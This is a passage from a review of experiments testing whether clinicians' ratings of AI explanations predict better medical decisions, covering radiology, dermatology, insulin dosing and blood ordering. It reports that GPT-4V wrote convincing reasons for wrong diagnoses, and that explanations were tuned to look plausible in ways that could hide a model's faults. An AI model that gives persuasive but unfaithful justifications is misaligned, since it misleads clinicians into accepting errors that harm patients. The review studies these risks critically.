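For every case, the physicians answered four questions on a seven-point scale: how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source, and whether they would consult it again. The quality rating was the average of the four answers. The physicians also either accepted the suggested diagnosis or gave another.

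The ratings did reflect the quality of the advice. Radiologists rated incorrect advice about a point lower than correct advice, and the other physicians rated it about 0.4 points lower. Yet 28% of the radiologists always followed incorrect advice (Maslej and colleagues cite this group), as did 42% of the other physicians. Average ratings can therefore differ clearly even when a large minority of clinicians notice nothing wrong.

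Radiologists rated the same advice about half a point lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but their diagnoses were just as accurate. Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, this is good evidence that a label can change ratings without changing decisions. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to matter, or that the radiologists' answers did not reflect their real attitudes.

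In the second experiment, reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 223 physicians the same cases, but this time all the advice was correct. For half of the cases, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area the diagnosis was based on. The physicians as a whole were more accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI, but they gave almost the same ratings under both labels, which is the opposite of the pattern in the first experiment.

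When advice came with arrows, physicians from internal and emergency medicine rated it 0.24 points higher and diagnosed 5.7 percentage points more cases correctly. Radiologists' gains were smaller, at 0.11 points and 3.4 percentage points, and could be due to chance. This is the most encouraging result so far for ratings as a predictor of better decisions, because the group whose ratings rose more also improved more in accuracy.

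However, when all the advice is correct, physicians are right whenever they agree with it, so an explanation that made them accept any advice, right or wrong, would have scored just as well. The quality rating also includes a question about agreement, so it partly measures the decision it is supposed to predict.

The same problem affects any attempt to correlate these ratings with correct diagnoses. Suppose every physician accepts the advice she rates highly and rejects the rest. A high rating then always accompanies a correct diagnosis when the advice is correct and a mistake when it is wrong. If six of eight suggestions are correct, high ratings will mostly accompany correct diagnoses, but only because most of the suggestions were correct. A study that pools all its cases can therefore find a positive correlation even if the ratings only reflect whether physicians were persuaded. Researchers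 have to look separately at the cases in which the AI is wrong.

The wrong advice in the first experiment may also have lowered the ratings of the right advice. Gaube and colleagues compared ratings for the cases that both experiments presented with correct advice and no arrows. The average rating of advice labelled as AI was 4.96 among physicians who had also received some wrong advice and 5.28 among those who had not. For advice labelled as a radiologist's, the averages were nearly equal, at 5.28 and 5.26. A panel that sees only an AI's good output may therefore rate it higher than users who have also seen its errors.

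### Dermatology questions with cited sources

The fullest evidence comes from a study of cited literature, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), which tested a system called CORA on 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. CORA answers questions about skin disease by searching clinical guidelines and a standard textbook. If the passages it finds are insufficient, it searches up to twice more. A language model then chooses an answer and lists the passages it used. The study used Llama-4 Scout, which a hospital can run on its own computers.

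Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, taken from medical exams, in three steps:

1. She chose an answer on her own.
2. She saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, and marked each passage as supporting the answer or not supporting it.
3. She kept her first answer or changed it.

The researchers told the physicians to judge support separately from whether they believed the answer, and placed a reminder above every rating. They hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks so that a respected source would not influence the ratings. They also highlighted the sentences relevant to the question or any answer option. They did not mention in the invitation that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

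Because the physicians had to check each passage, their ratings had a better chance than a usefulness score of predicting good decisions.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% before they saw CORA's answers to 82.6% afterwards. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

Chanda and colleagues then calculated Schemmer and colleagues' two rates, which were 64.3% for adopting correct advice and 64.6% for resisting wrong advice. Only 17 of the 23 harmful changes count towards the resistance rate, because CORA was right in the other six. The formula for decision benefit therefore gives a gain of 12.6 percentage points, slightly more than the 11.8 points observed.

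Both rates depended heavily on whether the physician had marked at least one of the passages as supporting CORA's answer.

| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who saw support usually went along with CORA, and whether CORA was right made little difference. They switched to a correct answer 77% of the time and abandoned their own correct answer for a wrong one 65% of the time. Physicians who saw no support seldom switched, so they avoided nearly all the wrong advice but also missed two-thirds of the corrections they could have made.

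### How much a supportive citation reveals

The rating clearly predicts whether a physician follows the AI. Whether it also predicts that the AI is right is a separate matter, and the study allows a fairly direct calculation. Three physicians rated the passages for each of 192 questions, and the researchers counted an answer as supported if at least two of the three found a supportive passage. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of answers:

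| | CORA's answer correct (168) | CORA's answer wrong (24) |
|---|---|---|
| Judged supported | 143 (85%) | 11 (46%) |
| Judged unsupported | 25 (15%) | 13 (54%) |

Physicians judged about 85% of the correct answers to be supported, but also about 46% of the wrong ones. A "supported" verdict was therefore about 1.9 times as likely for a correct answer as for a wrong one (the likelihood ratio). Because there were only 24 wrong answers, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.2 to 2.9.

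This is weak evidence. Before anyone looks at the citations, the probability that CORA is right is 87.5%. A "supported" verdict raises it to 92.9%. An "unsupported" verdict is more informative, but still leaves it at just under 67%.

In practice, a doctor has only her own opinion of the citations rather than the majority opinion of three, and the citations matter most when she disagrees with the AI. Among decisions where only the physician or only CORA was initially right, physicians judged that the citations supported 71% of CORA's correct answers and 48% of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5.

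These decisions also show how well the physicians used the information. When a physician saw support, CORA was right in 121 cases and she was right in 23. When she saw none, CORA was still right in 50 cases and she was right in only 25. Several simple strategies would have beaten what the physicians did:

| Strategy | Net gain in correct decisions |
|---|---|
| What the physicians did | 87 |
| Follow CORA only when a citation seems supportive | 98 |
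| Always follow CORA | 123 |

Physicians who ignored the citations and copied every answer would have done best. Rejecting the unsupported answers would have stopped them from abandoning 25 right answers, but they would also have missed 50 corrections. Rejection therefore makes sense only if abandoning a right answer does more than twice as much harm as leaving an error in place. That could well be the case for some diagnoses, such as a melanoma that the doctor had recognised.

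The researchers used only questions for which CORA judged that it had found sufficient evidence, which was 45.5% of the original set. This choice favours copying, because CORA's answers might have been worse on the remaining questions, and a lack of support might have been a better reason to doubt them.

### Did the citations cause the changes?

Chanda and colleagues in places describe their results as observational, so the results do not establish that convincing citations made physicians abandon right answers. Yet they sometimes write as if this were established, for example when they say that displaying citations "made an incorrect answer look grounded".

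One difficulty is that the physicians rated the passages after they had seen CORA's answer and chosen their own. A physician who was persuaded as soon as she read CORA's answer may have marked the passages as supportive because she already agreed with it. Her rating would then be a result of changing her mind, but it would still predict the change.

The study's figures give some reason to suspect that physicians' opinions influenced their ratings. When CORA was right, physicians who had already chosen the same answer judged that the passage supported it about 85% of the time, compared with 71% for those who had chosen another answer (percentages calculated from the published totals). If physicians had judged only the match between passage and answer, their first choice should have made no difference. But the questions physicians got wrong may have been harder and had less clear passages,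 so the gap does not prove that their opinions had an effect.

Question difficulty could also produce the link between support and switching. On some questions, a physician may need only a little thought to see that CORA's answer is better, and the passages may happen to be clear as well. She would then switch and report support even if she would have switched without any citation. The same link could appear when CORA is wrong, because an exam question may have a tempting wrong option that misleads both CORA and the physician on a second look, and textbooks are likely to contain plenty of text that seems to fit that option.

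The researchers could not rule this out because they did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. They also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations or that simply answered twice. Citations may therefore have contributed little to the overall improvement. On the larger set of exam questions, searching for sources raised Llama-4 Scout's own accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, so physicians might have gained nearly as much from the same model's answers without sources.

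The finding about resistance rests on 48 decisions, 23 with perceived support and 25 without. The difference between 34.8% and 92.0% is too large to attribute to ordinary chance, and the confidence intervals (17% to 53%, and 79% to 100%) do not come close to overlapping. But the intervals account only for differences in how easily physicians are persuaded, not for differences between questions. At CORA's error rate, only about 40 of the study's 320 questions had a wrong answer, and several physicians may have been misled by the same passage. A different set of questions could therefore give quite different percentages.

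The rating step may have changed the physicians' behaviour too. To rate a passage, they had to read it and decide whether it proved the answer, which a doctor in a busy clinic may not do. The 92% resistance to unsupported wrong answers is therefore probably higher than a hospital should expect.

Chanda and colleagues also argue, too strongly, that no source could truly have supported CORA's answer when it was wrong. An older textbook can support a treatment that a newer exam marks as wrong, and a physician who rates that passage as supportive has rated it correctly. The source is then at fault, and reading the passage more carefully would not help. Probably more cases are covered by their other explanation, that a passage can concern the right disease and drug without containing the fact that settles the question.

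With GPT-5 instead of Llama-4 Scout, CORA answered 93.0% of the larger question set correctly, but its remaining errors might come with equally or more convincing citations.

These doubts do not affect the likelihood ratio, which requires no assumption about causes. Whatever the reason, the physicians saw support for nearly half of the wrong answers. A hospital that used such ratings to decide which answers to trust would accept many of the wrong ones.

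Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that varies the answer and the evidence separately, to test whether the citations themselves change decisions. Physicians would see right and wrong answers, paired with passages that prove the answer, merely share its topic or contradict it. Some answers would have no citation.

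## Experiments that vary the quality of the explanation

When the same clinician rates an explanation and makes the decision, her rating may just reflect her decision. Researchers can avoid this by having specialists score the explanations and other people use them to make decisions. If the specialists' scores are a good guide, those people should make better decisions with the explanations that scored well.

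### An experiment with skin images

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this with 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. The lay people decided whether each photograph showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). The physicians and students had the harder task of typing in their three most likely diagnoses for images that mostly showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a lymphoma of the skin.

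Each participant judged 12 images with help from an AI model. The researchers assigned everyone at random to one of four kinds of output:

- a bare prediction, with the AI's confidence in it
- a heatmap of the areas of the image that contributed to the prediction
- three similar images with the same diagnosis as the prediction
- a short written list of reasons for the prediction

They also randomised the order of the decisions. Some participants gave a diagnosis on their own, then saw the AI's output and decided again. Others saw the AI's output from the start, then reconsidered their answer after the researchers hid the output.

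GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, wrote the lists of reasons, but another model made the diagnoses. The researchers gave GPT-4V each image with the other model's diagnosis and asked it to explain that diagnosis, right or wrong, so there is no reason to expect model fidelity from its text. In one case the other model had mistaken a harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues say that the text rarely described signs that weren't there, but often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see.

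The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right about 10 of the 12 for lay people and an average of 9.5 of the 12 for physicians. The figure for lay people is close to their model's real accuracy. But the physicians' model had a balanced accuracy of only 48% on the four main conditions in testing, so the advice they saw was much more accurate than it would have been in practice.

*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a new title. The detailed figures come from the preprint. Its main results match those reported for the published article in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, and in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, written for MIT.

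### How dermatologists scored the explanations

Three dermatologists scored every heatmap, set of similar images and list of reasons from 1 to 5 on two scales. Correctness was how accurate the explanation was for the skin in the image, and informativeness was how much it could support a diagnosis. Agreement between the dermatologists, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42 for correctness and 0.37 for informativeness. The researchers called an explanation high quality if its average score was at least 3 on both scales, and low quality otherwise.

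Splitting the explanations into high and low quality discards a lot of information. An explanation that averages 3.0 for informativeness can count as high quality while one that averages 2.67 counts as low, although the gap may come from a single dermatologist scoring them one point apart. If one dermatologist's scores have a reliability of about 0.4, the average of three dermatologists' scores has a reliability of about 0.67. That much noise, combined with an even split into two groups, would make a real link between explanation quality and decisions look roughly a third weaker than it is.

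A high score also doesn't mean the AI was right. The dermatologists gave high scores to some explanations of wrong predictions, and the physicians in the citation study similarly found support for nearly half of the wrong answers.

### Lay people gained most from text that scored badly

With the AI's help, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. It rose by 11 percentage points for harmless moles but by only half a point for melanomas, and the half-point rise could be due to chance.

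| Output | Change in accuracy, all images | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written reasons helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The change in accuracy differed between good and bad advice by 34.5 points with written reasons and by 23.2 points with a bare prediction, and the difference between these two gaps is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.032). Written reasons had an overall advantage of 2.9 points over a bare prediction, which could be due to chance.

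If these effects stayed the same with a different AI, written reasons would lead to more correct answers than a prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. The AI in this experiment was right 83% of the time, so the most persuasive explanation also produced the most correct answers. But this calculation treats a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm about a mole.

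The dermatologists' scores predicted these effects poorly. The next table, calculated from the study's statistical model, shows how much better or worse lay people did with low-scoring explanations than with high-scoring ones of the same kind.

| Explanation | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | −2.3 | −8.5 |
| Similar images | +3.9 | −7.2 |
| Written reasons | +9.6 | −1.1 |

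If the scores predicted better decisions, all six numbers would be clearly negative. Only the heatmaps fit that pattern in both columns. With written reasons, lay people improved more when the dermatologists had given the text low scores, at least when the AI was right. None of the model's quality terms was statistically significant, so the figures are also consistent with no relationship.

There is better evidence that a low score did not make text less persuasive. When the AI was right but the explanation was low quality, people given written reasons gained 9.3 points more than people given similar images and 11.3 points more than people given heatmaps. When the AI was right and the explanation was high quality, the formats did not differ detectably. The researchers made eight such comparisons, so one or two might look significant by chance. However, Zewe also reports that lay people found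 explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. This may be because a lay reader can find some trace of an "irregular border" on almost any mole.

### Physicians gained least from written reasons

Physicians working alone named the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases and included it among their three diagnoses in 16.1%. The AI greatly increased both percentages.

| Output | Gain for first diagnosis | Gain for top three diagnoses |
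|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heatmap | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written reasons | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Physicians who read written reasons gained the least on both measures. On the first diagnosis, they gained 8.1 points less than those who saw only the prediction, but the difference is not statistically significant, and plausible values run from 21 points worse to 4 points better. The prediction-only group gained the most on the first diagnosis, but the heatmap group gained slightly more on the top three, so Zewe's statement that physicians did best with only the prediction is true only of the first diagnosis.

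The physicians' results don't support using the dermatologists' scores as a guide either. Among physicians who saw similar images, the estimated difference between low- and high-scoring explanations was 0.8 points (p = 0.91). When the AI was right, written reasons were also the least helpful format at both quality levels, though most of the differences could be due to chance.

When the advice was correct and the explanations had high scores, physicians who read written reasons gained 60 points less than those who saw heatmaps. This difference is nearly three times the average gain from AI help, so it may come from a handful of cases. The supplement is also inconsistent about these heatmaps. According to its text, physicians did worse with them than with similar images, but according to its table, they did better. For both reasons, this result is weak evidence.

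Physicians also rated the explanations on questions such as whether the explanations helped them make the final decision. Physicians who gave higher ratings improved slightly more, but the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). This test has the same weakness as the sepsis experiment, which is that each physician gave only one set of ratings for all the cases.

Written reasons did seem to help physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 among physicians who read written reasons, compared with 0.08 among physicians without AI. When the AI was wrong, this benefit remained, whereas the other kinds of output made confidence a worse guide. This could matter in practice because a physician who knows when she is likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist. If the groups were of similar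 size, though, only about 40 physicians read written reasons. Among lay people, written reasons made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

### Were the physicians really resistant to wrong advice?

Wrong advice from the AI hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever kind of output it gave. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the AI's errors.

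However, the physicians had very few correct diagnoses for wrong advice to overturn. About half of them (76) would have given an unaided diagnosis first, and each saw an average of 2.5 wrong predictions, for a total of about 190 cases. If they were right in 11.5% of those cases, as they were overall, there were only about 22 correct diagnoses to overturn, or five or six for each kind of output. Lay people were right about 70% of the time, so wrong advice could have overturned far more of their answers.

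Accuracy also misses a kind of over-reliance. Suppose a physician wrongly diagnoses a rash as psoriasis, the AI wrongly suggests Lyme disease, and she changes her answer to Lyme disease. Both answers are wrong, so the study records no harm, although the patient may now get antibiotics. A fairer test of whether physicians resist wrong advice would count how often they adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, whatever their first diagnosis was.

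The medical students did the same task as the physicians, so comparing these two groups avoids the difference in difficulty between the lay and medical experiments. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether or not it was right. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they were wrong on every case that the AI got wrong, and the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students.

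But the label doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. A physician with an unaided accuracy of 11.5% who ignored the AI would still miss every such case about three-quarters of the time, and so would usually count as deferential. A lay person who ignored the AI would miss every such case only about 9% of the time. Physicians may have been labeled deferential less often than students because they were better at diagnosing skin disease. Since less skilled participants are more likely to get the label, it isn't surprising that deferential participants did worse before they saw any advice.

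The label also weakens the findings about the order of decisions. Seeing the AI's output first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the condition with written reasons. Final accuracy was almost the same in both orders. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This is sensible if an early suggestion anchors their thinking, but the accuracy figures don't show that committing first improves decisions.

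### Quality that researchers assign and quality they score afterwards

The researchers randomly assigned participants to different kinds of output, such as written reasons or heatmaps. If participants had chosen for themselves, the groups might also have differed in how much they trusted AI or how well they read images. With random assignment, the groups differed only in what they were shown, apart from chance, so a difference in their decisions is evidence of the output's effect.

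The researchers did not assign explanation quality in this way. The dermatologists only measured it, and it may depend on the image. A blurred photograph of an unusual rash is hard for GPT-4V to describe and for a physician to diagnose. Low-scoring explanations would then accompany bad decisions even if nobody read them. The bias could also run in the other direction, because people will judge an obviously harmless mole correctly however poor the explanation is. Recruiting more participants wouldn't remove the bias, because the differences are between images, and the lay experiment used only 82.

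In a stronger design, researchers would write a good and a poor explanation for the same image and prediction, and assign them to participants at random. A study of insulin doses comes closer to this, because the researchers deliberately made some explanations bad.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Under each dose, the system lists the ten factors that contributed most, with the direction and size of each effect. The method is related to SHAP and also measures the joint effect of two factors. Doctors reviewed early versions of the lists, and the researchers turned the doctors' objections into mathematical constraints on the explanations.

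The constraints greatly improved the explanations in specialists' judgment. Three endocrinologists compared the original and final explanations for 40 cases without knowing which was which. The original explanations listed 58.6% of the factors the endocrinologists considered most important, and the final ones listed 80.6%. The share of listed items with the right factor, direction and size rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

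Explanations can earn these higher scores by becoming less faithful to the model. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had fallen from 6 units to 3, and blood sugar after lunch had then risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. In the original explanation, this combination lowered the recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. A constraint reversed the sign, so that in the final explanation the combination raised the dose. But the dosing model was the same in both versions. If the model really had lowered the dose in response to rising blood sugar, the final explanation would have hidden a dangerous fault. Jin and colleagues object to making explanations more plausible in this way, without changing the model.

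Eight clinicians then chose doses for 40 patients without the AI, with its dose, and with both its dose and the final explanation. The researchers measured error by comparing the clinicians' doses with those set by three specialists.

| Help from the AI | Average error (units of insulin) | Average confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

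Clinicians were significantly more accurate with the full system than with no help, but adding the explanation to the dose made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. Junior clinicians accounted for most of the improvement. Senior clinicians also became more confident, although their doses hardly changed. Everyone received the types of help in the same order and saw the same cases each time, at least a week apart, so some of the improvement may also come from familiarity.

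For 10 cases, the researchers replaced the explanation with a faulty one by shuffling the factors and their effects, without telling the clinicians. The explanations then helped less and sometimes did harm, especially for junior clinicians. This is better evidence than the scores in the skin experiment that quality matters, because the researchers changed the explanation themselves.

This evidence is still limited. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the decline could come from clinicians sensibly feeling less sure after reading scrambled explanations. The test also compared sound explanations with scrambled ones, which differ far more than the options developers usually choose between. The clinicians never got to use the original explanations, so the study doesn't show whether the rise in alignment from 58.6% to 80.6% improved any doses.

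### Explanations that reveal a faulty model

The skin experiment did not settle whether clinicians reject a prediction when they see an absurd explanation for it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) had tested this earlier in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a vignette study with 457 hospital clinicians, who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted parts of the chest X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease.

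Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of about two points could easily be due to chance. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) also cite the study in *AI Consilium* as evidence that visual explanations did not remove the effect of biased advice.

A specialist scoring those heatmaps would presumably have rated them poorly, and the low ratings would have correctly indicated that nobody should trust the model. In this case, the specialists' ratings could have been more useful than the explanations.

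Wrong advice considerably lowered the hospital clinicians' accuracy but did not lower that of the physicians in the skin experiment. One likely reason is that the hospital clinicians started at 73.0% accuracy, so they had far more correct answers to change to wrong ones. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that primary care physicians are more independent, or that written reasons protect clinicians from wrong advice better than heatmaps do.

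*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of explaining an AI's advice on chest X-rays in a randomised experiment with 220 physicians. Local explanations marked the relevant area on the patient's own X-ray, while global ones showed a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. When the advice was correct, physicians were more accurate with local explanations than with global ones. They were also quicker to accept advice that came with a local explanation, whether the advice was right or wrong.

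The kind of explanation made no detectable difference to how useful the physicians found the advice. A developer who had asked only about usefulness would have concluded that the two kinds were equally good, although one led to more correct diagnoses and also made physicians more willing to accept mistaken advice. Bokov and colleagues describe another study that raises a similar concern. Explanations written by a language model made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

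### Do explanations that specialists like add anything to the prediction?

Several other experiments compare predictions with and without an explanation. They test whether an explanation that specialists find convincing improves decisions at all, but they don't vary the explanation's quality.

The most favourable results come from melanoma diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), an AI gave reasons that closely matched dermatologists' own, and the dermatologists became more confident and trusted the system more. Xu and colleagues cite the study as finding no significant difference in diagnostic performance. A follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a significant difference. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles,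 was 79.9% with the prediction alone and 82.7% with reasons added. Accuracy improved for 34 of the dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

This suggests that reasons aligned with specialists' own can help them a little. But no group saw less aligned reasons, so the improvement could have come from seeing any reasons, or from spending longer on the image.

Neurosurgeons gained less in what is apparently the brain-tumour experiment that Jin and colleagues reanalysed. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when the researchers added a heatmap, a further gain that was not statistically significant. The surgeons' scores for the heatmaps were strongly related to whether they agreed with the AI, yet the heatmaps barely improved their accuracy.

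An explanation can help people even when the AI's prediction is wrong. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, lay people interpreted radiology reports. In some tasks, their first judgment and the AI's prediction were both wrong, but seeing the explanation led them to the right answer. The formula for decision benefit leaves out such improvements. In the skin experiment, by contrast, written reasons made lay people more vulnerable to the AI's mistakes. Someone reading a report can compare the AI's reasons with the text, which may be easier than judging whether a mole is asymmetrical.

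The newest of these experiments concerns bleeding inside the skull. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports on a randomised crossover trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* with 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians. Each read 50 CT scans under three conditions: without AI, with only a prediction, and with a prediction and marks on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, which seems to be the trial's preprint, also describes eye-tracking and a think-aloud part.

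Correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. A clinician who is right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time with such advice. Rejecting correct advice reduced overall accuracy more than accepting wrong advice did, partly because an AI that is right 80% of the time gives clinicians four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to accept wrong advice.

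Clinicians also rated the marked scans as slightly more useful than bare predictions, by 0.12 points. This difference is hard to connect with the improvement in accuracy, because the accuracy figure compares marked scans with no AI rather than with bare predictions, and covers only cases in which the AI was right.

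## Experiments that compare explanation formats on opinion and performance

Developers can present the same prediction alone or with a bar chart, highlighted text or a paragraph of reasoning. Asking clinicians which format they like best is the easiest way to choose, but it works only if they also make their best decisions with that format. A few experiments have recorded both clinicians' opinions of several formats and their decisions when using them.

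### A chart with a written interpretation

An experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 compared three formats. Sixty-three doctors decided how much blood to order for patients about to have an operation, then saw an AI's recommendation and decided again. The recommendation came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with a SHAP chart and a short interpretation in clinical language. Every doctor used all three formats.

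| Average score | Result alone | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |
| Trust | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

(The last three rows are averages calculated from the published results for subgroups.)

The doctors rated the chart with an interpretation highest on all three opinion scales. The scores for satisfaction with the explanation make its advantage over the bare result look larger than it is, because the bare result had no explanation.

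Weight of advice measures how far a doctor moves from her first answer towards the AI's. If she plans to order two units of blood, the AI recommends six and she settles on five, the weight is 0.75 because she has moved three-quarters of the way. The weight is the same whether the patient turns out to need six units or two, so the experiment did not measure whether the doctors ordered the right amount.

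The best-liked format was also the most persuasive, which is good for patients only if the AI is usually closer to the right amount than the doctor is. When they saw only the AI's result, the 11 faculty members moved 34% of the way towards it, compared with 51% for the 43 residents. Adding the chart and interpretation raised this to 73% for both groups, so the explanation had a larger effect on the senior doctors. It did harm if they had held back because they knew better, but helped if their distrust was unfounded.

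Doctors' opinions predicted persuasion better in some departments than in others. Among the 20 doctors from surgical departments, trust rose from 25.1 with the bare result to 30.9 with the full explanation, but weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which could easily be chance. Among the 14 emergency doctors, trust rose by a similar amount, from 24.5 to 31.4, and weight of advice nearly doubled, from 0.43 to 0.83. A developer with only the trust scores would have expected the surgeons to change their orders too. These groups are small, so the contrast may not hold up.

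### Radiologists who found every format equally helpful

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, did measure correctness. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed in their own diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

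- a diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a differential diagnosis, which is a list of possible diagnoses, here five in order of likelihood with a brief justification for each
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

| | Bare diagnosis | Differential diagnosis | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first answer was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain in accuracy over working alone (percentage points) | +5.0 | +2.5 | +12.2 |
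| Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it and the explanation were right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it and the explanation were wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant, and it was significantly larger than the gains with the other two formats. Yet the three groups found GPT-4's output about equally helpful, so a hospital that asked only about helpfulness would have had no reason to choose the format with the best results. In Prinster and colleagues' X-ray experiment, accuracy also differed even though ratings of usefulness were equal.

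One case suggests how a differential diagnosis can mislead. A 59-year-old woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass in that eye socket and tumours in her liver. The correct diagnosis was melanoma of the eye. GPT-4 reached it when it reasoned step by step, but its differential diagnosis of five possibilities put "metastatic carcinoma" first and omitted melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages radiologists from thinking of a sixth possibility.

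They also argue that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists check the AI's answer. This is plausible, but the radiologists who saw the reasoning also received more correct answers. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, 15 when it gave only a diagnosis and 13 when it gave a ranked differential diagnosis. The three extra correct answers could account for much of the 9.7-point difference in accuracy between the reasoning and differential groups.

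The researchers checked this in two ways, with different results. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, reasoning kept its advantage over both other formats. But when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, radiologists were 94.0% accurate with reasoning, 95.8% with the differential diagnosis and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone. They note that this second analysis excludes the cases in which AI support made the most difference. It also excludes the cases in which only some formats were right, so the format itself probably explains only part of the gain.

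The rates at which radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis also need careful interpretation. GPT-4 was wrong about different cases in each format, and nobody recorded what the radiologists thought before they saw its answer. Some of them may have made the same mistake on their own.

The equal helpfulness ratings are not strong evidence either. Each radiologist saw only one format and could not compare it with the others. With about 25 radiologists in each group, the study could reliably detect only a large difference in ratings, around 0.8 standard deviations. Radiologists who had seen all three formats might well have preferred the reasoning, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the benefits "seem unrelated to subjective factors or preferences".

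### Four formats and almost no mistakes

*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four formats for an AI's explanations: a decision tree, a flowchart, a table, and text with the key evidence highlighted. In the study, 22 general practitioners each diagnosed 40 patients with lung disease, choosing from three options, such as early cancer, tuberculosis or inflammation. They had up to 90 seconds with each patient's information before they saw the AI's diagnosis and explanation. In half of the rounds, the researchers had the AI give more wrong diagnoses.

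| | Decision tree | Flowchart | Table | Highlighted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (out of 5) | 4.05 | 3.53 | 3.02 | 4.17 |
| Preferred by | 5 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 6.87 | 8.35 | 7.34 | 7.92 |
| Time per case (seconds) | 93 | 106 | 88 | 92 |
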